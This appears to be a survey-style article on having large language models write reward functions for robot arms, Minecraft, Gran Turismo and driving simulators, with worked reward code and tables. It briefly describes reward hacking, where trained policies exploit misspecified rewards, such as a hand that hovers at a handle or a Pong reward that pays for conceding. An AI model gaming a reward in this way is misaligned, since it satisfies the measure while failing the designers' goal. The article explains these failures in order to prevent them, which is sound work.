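# Using large language models to write reward functions for robots, video games and driving

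## Background: reward functions and the common method

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, computed by code called the reward function. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Engineers have traditionally written the reward function by hand, which is one of the harder parts of applying reinforcement learning to robots, video games and driving. Since 2023 researchers have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write it instead. The model receives a description of the environment and the task and writes a reward function, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses that function to train an agent.

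### A robot arm and a cube

Suppose a simulated robot arm has to lift a cube from a table and hold it at a marked height for two seconds. At each short time step, the agent observes the state of the scene. In *Basic Manipulation*, a worked example for the robot simulator SAPIEN, the observation consists of the positions and speeds of the arm's joints, the position and orientation of the cube, and the offset between cube and gripper. The agent then chooses an action, in this case a command to the joints. The simulator computes the next state, and the reward function returns a number. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to actions.

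*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formal definition of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … over a whole run. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

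Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The algorithm records runs of that policy, called rollouts, estimates which actions tended to precede high total reward, and makes those actions more likely. It repeats this process, often for millions of steps. The reward is the only information the algorithm gets about the task, so if the reward function rewards the wrong behavior, training produces a policy that behaves that way.

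### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest and most faithful reward for the cube task is 1 when the arm has held the cube at the marker for two seconds, and 0 at every other step. This is called a sparse reward. An untrained arm will almost never grip a cube, raise it and hold it still by accident, so nearly every rollout scores 0. A near miss scores the same as a hopeless attempt, which leaves the algorithm with nothing to learn from.

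A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress. SAPIEN's example has two components. The reaching component is 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance in metres between the gripper and the cube. Because tanh(10d) is 0 when d is 0 and approaches 1 as d grows, this component rises from near 0 to 1 as the gripper approaches the cube. The lifting component is the cube's height in metres above its resting position, divided by 0.02, so each 2 cm of lift adds 1. The table shows the value each reward would have during one attempt if the marker were 10 cm up.

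| Moment in the attempt | Sparse reward | Reaching | Lifting | Dense total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 30 cm from the cube | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Gripper 10 cm away | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Gripper 2 cm away | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cube in the gripper, 2 cm up | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Cube at the marker, after two seconds | 1 | 1.00 | 5 | 6.00 |

With the dense reward, an arm that drifts towards the cube scores higher than one that drifts away, and training can build on that difference. But the lifting component has no upper limit, so an arm that carried the cube past the marker would score higher than one that stopped there. The task as stated needs another component for holding still. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark paper from researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, uses a three-part sum of this kind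 (reach, lift, hold) as its standard example.

The same paper describes a trade-off between sparse and dense rewards. A sparse reward that only signals success matches what the designer wants, but may give too little information to learn from. A dense reward adds terms that speed up learning, but these can steer the policy towards other behaviour. In the worst case they lead to reward hacking, where the policy gets high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

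Adding such guiding terms to a reward is called reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that one form of it never changes which policy is best. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′. Over a run, the terms cancel in pairs and leave only a quantity that depends on the starting state, not on the agent's actions. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

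This guarantee does not cover SAPIEN's cube reward, which depends at each step on the arm's distance from the cube, not on the change in that distance. An arm that hovers beside the cube therefore keeps receiving reward. Lifting the cube gives a larger reward than hovering, which is probably enough to discourage hovering, but that depends on the designer having chosen sensible numbers.

### How people write reward functions by hand

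Designers mostly guess at a reward function, train the agent, look at the result and guess again. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which describes one of the best-known systems for generating rewards, cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were sub-optimal. The survey, from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), covered only 24 expert practitioners and asked about their most recent reward function. Evidence from driving is similar. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected researchers' own accounts of how they had arrived at the rewards in eight publications. In all eight cases, they had tuned a weighted sum by hand until the agent behaved acceptably.

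Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience write reward functions. The task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. The reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty. Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward function whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

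One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. Under this reward function, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step, although the values look reasonable as a ranking of situations. Most participants (83%) also judged how good each situation was on its own, whereas the algorithm maximises the total reward.

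Booth and colleagues also trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions for the grid world and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the real task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost no relation to the first (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). So whether a reward function is good depends on the training procedure used with it, and reading the code is not enough to tell.

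### The reward generation problem

The formal statement of the language model's task goes back to work by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto in 2009, who distinguished between the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness measure that the designer uses to judge the result. The two functions can be quite different. In the cube task, the reward might be the three-part sum, while the fitness is the share of attempts that end in a two-second hold, so eight successes in ten attempts give a fitness of 0.8.

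Ma and colleagues adapted this in the Eureka paper to the case where a program writes the reward, and called it the reward generation problem. The inputs are a text that states the task and an environment specified in code. The output is reward code R, and the aim is to make

F(A(R))

as large as possible. A is the training procedure, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. F is the fitness measure, which takes a policy and returns a score.

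Each evaluation of the formula takes a lot of computation, because the only way to find A(R) is to run the training. A search that tries ten candidates in each of five rounds, with a million simulation steps per candidate, uses 50 million steps. This limited earlier attempts to automate the search. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, methods that evolved free-form reward programs needed a great many evaluations, while methods that used less computation needed either a person to fix the form of the reward in advance or access to the inner workings of the agent's learning. A language model can use what it has learned about programming, together with the task description, to propose plausible candidates from the start.

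### The common method

Most published systems follow the same sequence.

1. *Describe the environment and the task.* Researchers give the language model a task description and information about the environment, often its source code. If the environment comes with a reward function of its own, they normally withhold it.
2. *Generate code.* The model writes one or more candidates, usually Python functions that add up several weighted components.
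3. *Check the code.* A program runs each candidate to catch errors. Some systems also try to estimate its quality before spending any training on it. CARD, for instance, keeps rollouts from earlier rounds and tests whether the new reward function ranks the successful ones above the failures.
4. *Train.* A standard algorithm trains at least one policy on each surviving candidate. This is the inner loop.
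5. *Judge.* A fitness measure, a person or another model assesses the trained policies.
6. *Revise.* The system keeps the best candidate, or several, and returns it to the language model together with feedback on what happened in training. The model writes new candidates, and the outer loop begins again.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives a recorded example of one round on a simulated task in which a robot arm presses a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions from one description, and all eight passed the check in step 3. The best reward function produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, while the worst produced one that never succeeded. Much of the effort in this field goes into steps 4 to 6 because the check cannot detect such differences.

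In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, which applies the method to a racing game, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) observed that systems for robots, video games and driving "largely follow the same blueprint". They said the systems differ mostly in their application and in how they automatically evaluate candidate reward functions. Several assume that a fitness measure is available, while others have none and rely on a person to comment on each trained agent.

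The 2026 benchmark gives this observation some support, since it includes 14 published methods as different settings of one program. Two of them are included only in simplified form, one because it searches exhaustively through a fixed set of rewards and the other because it plans movements with a physics model instead of training a policy. The other 12 differ in settings such as the number of candidates per round, the feedback given to the language model, and whether the search has access to the benchmark's own score.

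### Writing the reward or being the reward

A language model can also score the agent's behaviour directly, without writing reward code. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a review of the field, identifies that paper as the first study to use a large language model for reward design.

Their prompt to GPT-3 had four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (as a few examples or a short phrase), a text version of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether this met the objective. A small program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. Agents trained on this reward matched the user's objective with an average accuracy of 0.90 in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects, 0.88 in simple two-player matrix games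 such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 0.80 in a longer negotiation over books, hats and balls. Agents trained on the true reward reached 1.0, 1.0 and 0.84.

This approach is attractive because it allows objectives that nobody can write as a formula. A user who wants a "versatile" negotiator, for example, can pick out examples of versatile bargaining much more easily than they can define it. Reward code can use only the variables that the environment exposes, so a person or a model has to translate the objective into those variables.

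The main drawback is cost, because the model must judge every piece of behaviour that earns a reward throughout training. Kwon and colleagues had limited resources for querying GPT-3, so for the two simpler games they collected its answers in batches, saved them and used them as the reward. That works when a game has a few dozen possible situations. A robot arm hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so a dense reward over a million training steps would take a million calls to the model. With reward code, the model does its work before training starts, and the resulting function takes as little compute to run as any other few lines of Python.

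Code is also easier to inspect. Cao and colleagues call models that give scores directly "implicit" and reward code "explicit", and note that people can read, evaluate and improve explicit rewards. An engineer who reads the code for the cube reward can see that the lifting term has no upper limit and add one. A bare score from a model doesn't show an engineer what to fix. The same is true of a related technique, in which a vision-language model, one that takes images as well as text, measures how closely a camera image matches a sentence describing the goal. The Gran Turismo paper points out that this technique also requires access to the model's internal representations, which rules out models available only as a service.

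Using reward code also takes a lot of computation, because the outer loop trains many policies that it then discards. Several systems therefore combine the two approaches. The language model writes code that computes the reward at every step, and a model scores behaviour only at the end of each round, to decide which trained policy is best. This requires a handful of judgements per round instead of one per step. The 2026 benchmark paper suggests that vision-language models may eventually be able to output reward values directly, without a program.

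## What the language model is told about the environment and the task

Systems differ widely in how they describe the environment and the task to the language model, the first step of the common method. Some researchers paste in the simulator's source code, while others write a page of description by hand. When a person prepares more of this material, the model does less of the reward design itself.

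### Source code with the reward removed

In Eureka, Ma and colleagues give the model the environment's source code without the reward function. The code only has to expose the state and action variables, so the same prompt works for very different robots. A script extracts only the parts of the code that define those variables, because a whole file may not fit into the model's input and because the researchers did not want to leak the simulator's internals. Where source code is unavailable, they suggest supplying the same information through the simulator's programming interface. LEARN-Opt, a later system, uses no source code.

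In *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) also give the model source code, in this case from Highway-env, a simulator of cars on a multi-lane road. They argue that code describes an environment more precisely and briefly than prose, and lets the model find useful variables directly. The driving code consists of several connected classes, so their prompt also explains how the environment, observations, road and vehicles relate, and asks the model to consider the number of lanes and the traffic density. They credit this guidance with producing error-free code, although their experiments do not include a run without it.

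Showing the model the environment's code takes the least preparation, but the code must be readable and the model must be able to trace each variable through it. The model may also recall the original reward function from its training data. Ma and colleagues note that their two robot benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ends. Highway-env dates from 2018, and Han and colleagues mostly used Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024. They argue that varying the lanes and traffic kept the model from relying on what it had already seen. But the official reward function is in the public repository, so the model could still have learned it.

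### Descriptions prepared by a person

*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the language model a summary of the environment instead of its source code. An expert writes the summary once for each environment, describing the robot and the objects as Python classes with a type and a comment for each attribute. The summary includes a cube's position, for example, but not how the simulator moves the cube. Xie and colleagues chose this format because they could reuse one prompt across environments and because language models have been trained on a lot of similar Python.

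For city driving in the simulator AirSim, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, also write a Python class, but include only some of the available variables. The class lists the car's position, orientation and speed, whether it has collided, its last four steering values, its distance from the nearest point on the route, and the distance to any object ahead, up to 20 metres. The policy drives from camera images, so the reward function can use measurements that the policy never receives. To keep the language model from relying on recall, Hazra and colleagues rename variables and leave out the simulator's name, but the model could still recognise AirSim because the class contains calls from its public interface, such as `simGetCollisionInfo`.

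Commercial games rarely come with readable source code. In the Gran Turismo work, Ma and colleagues give the model a list of data fields for the cars and the course, each with a name, a type and a comment. They leave out the dynamics, the rules by which the game moves the cars, and rely on the model's existing knowledge of physics and racing. The model has to infer, for instance, that a car cutting a corner gains time. The team acknowledges in a footnote that they put effort into naming and commenting the fields properly beforehand.

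*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the game Minecraft to the language model in ordinary text. The prompt lists the inputs to the reward function: the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the agent's inventory, its health and its past positions. It also explains that the agent moves 0.2 metres per step, turns 15 degrees at a time, and typically has to stand still and strike for 60 steps to break a block. Without that last fact, the model might well write a reward function that penalises standing still and so discourages mining.

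Li and colleagues deliberately left out strategy, such as how to explore or the need to avoid lava, but the line between fact and strategy is not always clear. The prompt for finding a tree on the plains mentions that wood is sparse there and the agent may have to walk a long way. For the diamond search, the list of block names includes lava and the objective includes avoiding death, yet the first reward function had no specific penalty for lava. The model added one only after another model had analysed runs in which the agent burned to death. Language models have presumably learned that lava kills in Minecraft, but they do not reliably use such knowledge unprompted.

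### The same task in two styles

The cube task from the previous section shows what this preparation involves. Here is an invented prompt in the source-code style:

```python
# Task: lift the cube to the marker and hold it there for two seconds.
class LiftCube(Env):
    def step(self, action):
        self.arm.set_targets(self.q + 0.05 * action)
        self.sim.advance(0.05)
        self.q, self.dq = self.arm.read_joints()
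        self.tip = self.arm.tip_position()
        self.cube = self.sim.position("cube")
        near = abs(self.cube[2] - self.goal_z) < 0.01
        self.held = self.held + 1 if near else 0
        # reward code removed
```

And here is the same task as a list of observations with a few facts:

```text
Task: lift the cube to the marker and hold it there for two seconds.
Inputs to the reward function:
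- gripper_to_cube: distance from gripper to cube, in metres
- cube_height, marker_height: heights above the table, in metres
- fingers_touching: True if both fingers touch the cube
- steps_at_marker: steps in a row with the cube within 1 cm of the marker
Facts: one step lasts 0.05 seconds. The cube is 4 cm wide.
```

With the first prompt, the model has to recognise that `cube[2]` is a height and that two seconds means 40 steps, and it has to calculate the distance between gripper and cube. With the second, a person has already done most of this. The second prompt also includes a contact signal that the first lacks, `fingers_touching`, which more or less suggests rewarding a grasp. Under either prompt, the model still has to decide that the arm should reach, grip, lift and hold, and how much to reward each stage.

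### What happens without names

Both prompts rely on names that a reader can understand. *OCTAX* (Radji, Michel and Piteau, 2025) tested a model on code without such names. OCTAX is a set of 21 arcade games for CHIP-8, a 1970s virtual machine with 16 registers, which are numbered slots that each hold a small number. The games keep scores and lives in these registers, but each game uses them differently. To turn a game into a training environment, somebody has to find out which register holds the score and which condition ends the game.

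Radji and colleagues had written these two functions by hand for each game. They then gave GPT-4o-mini the game's assembly code (the low-level instructions that the machine runs), without labels or documentation, and asked it to write the same functions. In the prompt, they suggested looking for registers that count up or down, asked for evidence from the code, and warned that several conditions might combine to end a game.

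The model's score function matched the hand-written one exactly in 12 games (57%), but its game-over function matched in only 4 (19%). The model did well when each register had a single purpose. In *Submarine*, for instance, the code adds 5 to register 7 for a hit and checks whether register 8 has reached zero, and the model got both functions right.

*Pong* was harder because a single register holds both players' scores, one in each digit. The correct function subtracts the opponent's digit from the player's. The model's function returned the whole number, which also rises when the opponent scores, so an agent trained on it would earn reward for conceding a point. *Space Flight* ends when the lives run out or when a progress counter passes a limit, but the model's code checked only one unrelated register. In *Blinky*, a Pac-Man clone, the model chose registers that the game's code uses for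 drawing.

These figures probably understate what current models can do. Radji and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini for its low price and did not let it run or debug its code. They also counted only exact matches, although another register might sometimes give a usable reward. Still, the failures show how much names and comments help in the other systems, and that the preparation for Gran Turismo was real design work.

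Good names help only if the model uses them exactly. Li and colleagues describe how a model might penalize "magma" where Minecraft's block list has "lava". Such code can run without an error, but the penalty never applies.

### Helper functions and examples

Some prompts also list functions that are likely to be useful. Xie and colleagues include NumPy and SciPy routines for distances between sets of points and for rotations, with their input and output types and a short explanation. The model then doesn't have to write its own geometry code, which is error-prone, but a person has to anticipate which functions the tasks will need.

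The prompt can also include a worked example. The system keeps a library of instructions paired with reward code that is known to work. It converts each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored instruction closest to the new one, and adds that pair to the prompt. Xie and colleagues used one example at a time because input length was limited, and removed the expert's solution to the task at hand so that the model could not copy it. The example clearly helped on two of the harder manipulation tasks. However, it also shows the model how an expert divides a similar task into stages, so the result is weaker evidence of what the model can design from a description alone.

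### Choosing which variables the reward may use

An environment may have far more variables than a good reward function needs. Most systems let the model choose which ones to use. In Eureka, only the best candidate from each round reaches the next, so information about earlier attempts can be lost. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, keep a record across all rounds. Their "reward observation space" is the set of variables that a reward function uses and the operations it performs on them.

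The record is a table with a row for each variable, showing how many candidates have used it and how much credit it has received for their success. After training, the system divides a policy's success rate equally among the variables in its reward function. If a function with four variables leads to a success rate of 0.6, each variable receives 0.15. Runs that fail to execute add nothing. In the prompt, the system then encourages the model to try variables that have received a lot of credit but appeared in few candidates. The table takes far less text than resending every old candidate, but the equal split is crude because a useless variable in a good reward function receives as much credit as the one that mattered.

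The search also separates choosing variables from deciding how to combine them. In odd-numbered rounds, the model looks for a different set of variables. In even-numbered rounds, if the best candidate's success rate has reached a threshold, the model keeps that candidate's variables and changes how the code combines them. Otherwise, it continues choosing variables. In those cases it receives only the first and last logical lines of the best candidate's code, which keeps it from copying a mediocre solution.

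Heng and colleagues compared this method with Eureka on 20 simulated tasks for a pair of robot hands, using GPT-4 and five rounds of 16 candidates for both. Their method had a higher success rate on nine tasks, the same rate on five and a lower rate on six. Winning nine of the 15 tasks that weren't tied is a narrow lead, since a fair coin gives nine or more heads in 15 tosses about 30% of the time. They attribute the six losses to thresholds that were too high, which kept the search from moving past choosing variables. When they lowered the threshold to 0.1 on two of those tasks, their method did slightly better than Eureka, with success rates of 0.54 against 0.50 and 1.00 against 0.96.

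Tests of the separate parts give better evidence that the table itself helps. On a door-closing task, adding the table raised the success rate from 0.37 to 0.59. Heng and colleagues left out nine simpler robot tasks because those environments have few variables and Eureka already handles them well, so the method is mainly of interest for environments with many variables to choose from.

### Wording the task

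Task texts range from a general wish to something close to a specification.

| Work | Task text | Exact conditions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues | "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship" | A car is out of bounds if any tyre leaves the racing area |
| Highway driving, Han and colleagues | Reach a high speed, avoid collisions, prefer the right side of the road | None |
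| Minecraft diamond search, Li and colleagues | Find and approach a diamond, avoid death | Start at height 11 with an iron pickaxe; finish within 2 metres of a diamond |
| City driving, Hazra and colleagues | Drive smoothly near the centre of the road without crashing or standing still | Speed of 9.0–10.5 m/s; 1,000 steps |

The Gran Turismo team kept its sentence vague on purpose, to limit the influence of its own ideas about a good reward. The model still included the obvious terms, and all 200 of the generated reward functions that the team analysed covered collisions, track limits and forward progress. But "good sportsmanship" does not specify how bad a light touch between cars is, or how many places a driver may gain by risking one. One of the researchers supplied that kind of judgement later, by watching the best agent after each round and writing comments for the next prompt. With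 these comments, all ten runs ended with an agent within the limits for collisions and time off the track, compared with only three when a model wrote the comments.

When the task text is exact, a person has largely decided what to reward before the model starts. The expert-written reward that Hazra and colleagues use for comparison has four components: staying near the route, keeping to a speed of 9 to 10.5 m/s, steering smoothly and keeping a distance from obstacles. The task text covers the first three, with the same speed limits, and the list of variables includes the distance sensor for the fourth. The highway text, which Han and colleagues took from the simulator's official repository, likewise mentions speed, collisions and lane position, and the generated reward function they print has exactly those three components. In both cases the model still had to find suitable formulas and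 weights.

A longer instruction can also make the task easier to learn. Xie and colleagues contrast "clean up the desk" with an instruction to pick up the items and put them in the drawer below. The second divides the task into stages, which gives the model intermediate goals to reward. Some gaps in an instruction only become visible after training. When they asked for a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, they did not specify which way up, and a user had to correct the result after watching it.

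A related problem is that the task text and the code that measures success may not mean the same thing when different people write them. Heng and colleagues therefore give both to a separate language model, which rewrites the text to fit a fixed template covering the robots and objects, their starting conditions, the goal states and what may happen afterwards. The model that writes the reward is never given the success code, but some of the code's content can reach it through the rewritten text. In their tests, this rewriting alone improved results only marginally.

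## The form of the reward code and how it is checked

Once the language model has a description of the environment and the task, it writes the reward. Some systems only let the model fill in settings in a human-built interface, while others let it write any Python code. A fixed interface prevents many mistakes but rules out many useful rewards.

### Filling in a fixed interface

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, fixed the form of the reward in advance:

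R = −(w₁r₁² + w₂r₂² + …)

Each r equals 0 when some condition holds, and each w is a weight. For the height of a robot's torso, r is the actual height minus a target height. A four-legged robot that should stand upright at 0.65 m but is still on all fours at 0.30 m has r = −0.35, which lowers its reward by about 0.12 at a weight of 1. The researchers wrote a set of such terms for each robot and chose default weights that gave the terms roughly equal influence. The language model sets the targets and can switch a term off.

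The system calls GPT-4 twice. The first call, the "Motion Descriptor", turns the user's request into a completed form, with entries such as the pitch of the torso in degrees or the object that the hand should approach. The second call, the "Reward Coder", translates the form into calls to ready-made functions. For the request to lift an apple to 0.5 m, the code might be:

```python
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "apple")
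set_obj_z_position_reward("apple", 0.5)
execute_plan()
```

A model-predictive controller uses the reward code directly, without any training. It simulates short sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest total reward, carries out that sequence's first action and then plans again. Users see the result almost at once, so they can correct it. In one demonstration, four instructions were enough to make a simulated four-legged robot stand up and moonwalk.

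Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a five-fingered hand. It solved 90%. A rival method, in which GPT-4 wrote programs out of ready-made movements such as closing the hand, solved 50%. Without the Motion Descriptor, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for opening the drawer but none for moving the hand to the handle. The form prevents this because its first line specifies where the palm should go, so a person has in effect supplied that step.

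The interface needs a separate form for each type of robot, and its reward cannot change over time. Later researchers used it as a baseline for free-form code, but they replaced the planner with reinforcement learning, so their comparisons give some evidence about the interface but little about the original system. Ma and colleagues found that it kept up with Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole and fell far behind on tasks for two robot hands, although their version gave every term the same weight. Xie and colleagues could apply it to only two of their tasks in ManiSkill2, a set of simulated robot tasks. The interface treats each object as a single point, which is too crude for pushing a chair.

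### Code that only measures progress

Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, let the model write its own code, but the code only measures how far the task has come. For the cube task from the earlier sections, such a function might look like this:

```python
def progress(self):
    reach = self.dist(self.gripper_pos, self.cube_pos)
    height = self.cube_pos[2]
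    return [reach, height], [False, True]
```

The second list records that the distance should fall and the height should rise. The model does not have to specify how much weight a centimetre of lift gets relative to a centimetre of reach.

A fixed program turns these measurements into a reward. It estimates the range of each measure, divides that range into bins and combines the bins across measures, so that every state falls into one combined bin. In addition to the sparse reward for success, the agent receives a bonus proportional to 1/√c, where c is the number of times it has visited the current bin. If the first visit to a bin earns 1 unit, the hundredth earns 0.1. Hovering beside the cube therefore soon earns little, and the agent has a reason to try states it has rarely reached.

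Sarukkai and colleagues tested this on Bi-DexHands, a set of 20 tasks for two robot hands. GPT-4 Turbo wrote four progress functions per task, and the researchers kept the one whose policy succeeded most often. The average success rate was 0.59, which is 13 percentage points above the human-written baseline and 4 above Eureka, which trained 80 policies per task. On the hardest task, throwing two objects between the hands, a longer run of two billion simulation steps reached a success rate of 0.55, while the other methods stayed at zero.

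Part of the gain may come from a newer language model, since Ma and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. The progress method also uses the success signal during training, whereas Eureka uses it only to rank finished policies and write feedback. This difference matters little in a simulator that can detect success, but it matters where only a person can judge the result.

When Sarukkai and colleagues removed the counting and used the sum of the progress values directly as the reward, the average success rate fell to 0.45. On a task with a kettle and a bucket, the rate fell from 0.83 to zero. When they kept the counting but replaced the progress function with a generic way of grouping similar states, the average was 0.34. Both tests used one training run per task, so the results for individual tasks are less certain than the averages.

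The model could still write a bad progress function. The prompt normally lists three helper functions, all for distances between positions or orientations. Without them, the model averaged an object's speed into the progress measure on a catching task, and success fell from 0.76 to zero. In another test, the model had to choose the bins itself. It guessed the wrong range for several measures on a cup-turning task, and success fell from 0.97 to zero, though the change did not affect two other tasks. The method works best when the model names the relevant quantities and the program sets the numbers.

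### Free-form code: sums and stages

Most of the systems in the earlier sections let the model write the whole reward function, usually as a weighted sum of components. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues ask the model to return each component along with the total, so that a program can record how each one changes during training. Their prompt also suggests exponentials to keep components within a fixed range. Each exponential has a named constant, called a temperature, that sets how sharply the component reacts.

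A plain sum rewards every part of the task at once. A staged reward uses if-statements so that some components count only after an earlier step has succeeded. Xie and colleagues give an example of each for the same ManiSkill2 task, lifting a 4 cm cube by 20 cm. GPT-4 wrote the sum from a description alone, and the staged version after also receiving an expert's reward function for another task.

The sum subtracts 0.4 times the gripper's distance from the cube in metres, adds 0.2 for a grip, and subtracts 0.4 times the cube's distance from the target height. The staged version gives up to 1 for reaching, 1 for a grip, and up to 1 for height, but only while the arm is gripping. Once the cube is up and the arm is still, it gives a flat 5. The table shows the reward each version gives per step, leaving out the sum's small penalty for large movements.

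| Moment in the attempt | Plain sum | Staged |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper 30 cm from the cube | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Gripper at the cube, still open | −0.07 | 1.00 |
| Cube gripped, on the table | 0.13 | 2.24 |
| Cube gripped, 10 cm up | 0.17 | 2.54 |
| Cube 20 cm up, arm still | 0.19 | 5.00 |

The values in both columns rise from top to bottom, so both reward functions put the moments in the right order. But in the plain sum, lifting the cube all the way adds less than 0.07, while closing the gripper adds 0.20. An arm that grips the cube but leaves it on the table gets about two thirds of the maximum reward. In the staged version it gets less than half, and the reward jumps when the arm finishes the task. Xie and colleagues found the staged code more effective on this task.

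The prompt recommended nested if-statements, but GPT-4 used them well only when it had an example to follow. Newer models may well not need an example.

To test the form of the code separately from the model, Xie and colleagues removed all the if-statements from reward functions written by human experts. The simplified functions did about as well as GPT-4's unaided code on three easier tasks but failed on three harder ones. This is a good argument against interfaces that allow only sums, at least for tasks with several steps.

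### A reward function line by line

Ma and colleagues print a reward function from Eureka for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. They use it to show how the model edits its own code from round to round. Here is the edited version, shortened and rewritten for a single hand:

```python
turn_error = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2
turning = exp(-30 * turn_error)
gap = min(distance(tip, object_pos) for tip in fingertips)
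closeness = clip(exp(-10 * gap), 0, 1)
speed = norm(object_angvel)
penalty = exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5)) if speed > 0.5 else 0
reward = 0.5 * turning + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * penalty
```

`turn_error` compares the object's orientation with the target. Simulators usually store an orientation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers. Multiplying two quaternions entry by entry and adding the products gives 1 when they are identical, which makes the error 0.

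`turning` converts the error into a score between 0 and 1. An object that is 30 degrees off scores 0.60, and one that is 90 degrees off scores 0.01. The first draft used a temperature of 20 instead of 30, which gave scores of 0.71 and 0.05. Raising the temperature to 30 makes the reward stricter, but it also gives the hand less guidance when the object is still far from the target.

`gap` is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and `closeness` is 1 when `gap` is zero and falls as `gap` grows. The edit fixed an error in the first draft, where the model had added the raw distance to the reward, so the hand received more reward for keeping its fingers away from the object.

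`speed` measures how fast the object is spinning, and `penalty` is a new component that should presumably discourage fast spinning. In fact it does nearly the opposite:

| Spin speed (radians per second) | Penalty | Cost after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.190 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.074 |
| 1.50 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The penalty jumps to almost its full size just above the threshold, then shrinks as the object spins faster, and is close to zero at 1.5 radians per second. The prompt's advice about exponentials may have led to this mistake. An expression like exp(−x) suits a reward that should shrink as an error grows, but here the code subtracts it. Writing 1 − exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) instead would make the penalty start at 0 and rise with speed.

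`turn_error` has a less obvious problem. Reversing the sign of all four numbers in a quaternion leaves the orientation unchanged. If the simulator reports the reversed version, an object in exactly the right orientation gets the largest possible error and almost no reward. One of the helper functions Sarukkai and colleagues supply for comparing orientations avoids this because it gives the same result for either sign.

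The reward function may still work in training. The turning component has the largest weight, and a hand that has to reach one target after another may even benefit from spinning the object quickly. But the code can't be relied on to keep the object slow. An engineer can find such mistakes in seven lines of Python, but only by working out some values, because the variable names are misleading.

### Setting the weights

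Badly chosen weights can make a reward function fail even when every component is sensible. Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, describe a robot meant to open a cabinet. The reward function gave a high weight to reaching the handle and a low weight to pulling it, so the robot learned to touch the handle and stay there. A clumsy pull could lose contact, which would reduce the reward by more than the pull added.

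Language models are not good at choosing such numbers in advance. Some systems therefore take the decision away from the model. Li and colleagues' Minecraft system, for example, keeps only the sign of the values that the generated code returns. In Eureka, the model rescales components itself after it receives their recorded values. Zeng and colleagues instead have the model compare outcomes, which it is better at, in a method they call self-alignment.

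1. GPT-4 writes a reward function with all its numbers as adjustable parameters, and training begins.
2. At regular intervals, a program samples rollouts and describes each one in text by the values of the reward's variables at the last step, such as the cube's distance from its goal.
3. GPT-4 ranks the rollouts from best to worst. The current reward function ranks them too.
4. Where the two rankings disagree, the program searches for parameters that bring the reward function closer to GPT-4's ranking. It also includes some pairs on which they agree, so that the new parameters do not undo what was already right.
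5. If the rankings agree but the policy still rarely succeeds, GPT-4 suggests which parameters to raise or lower. The program uses only the direction and finds the size of the change itself.

The search in step 4 allows for mistakes in GPT-4's ranking. It assumes that the probability of GPT-4 preferring rollout A to rollout B is

exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B))

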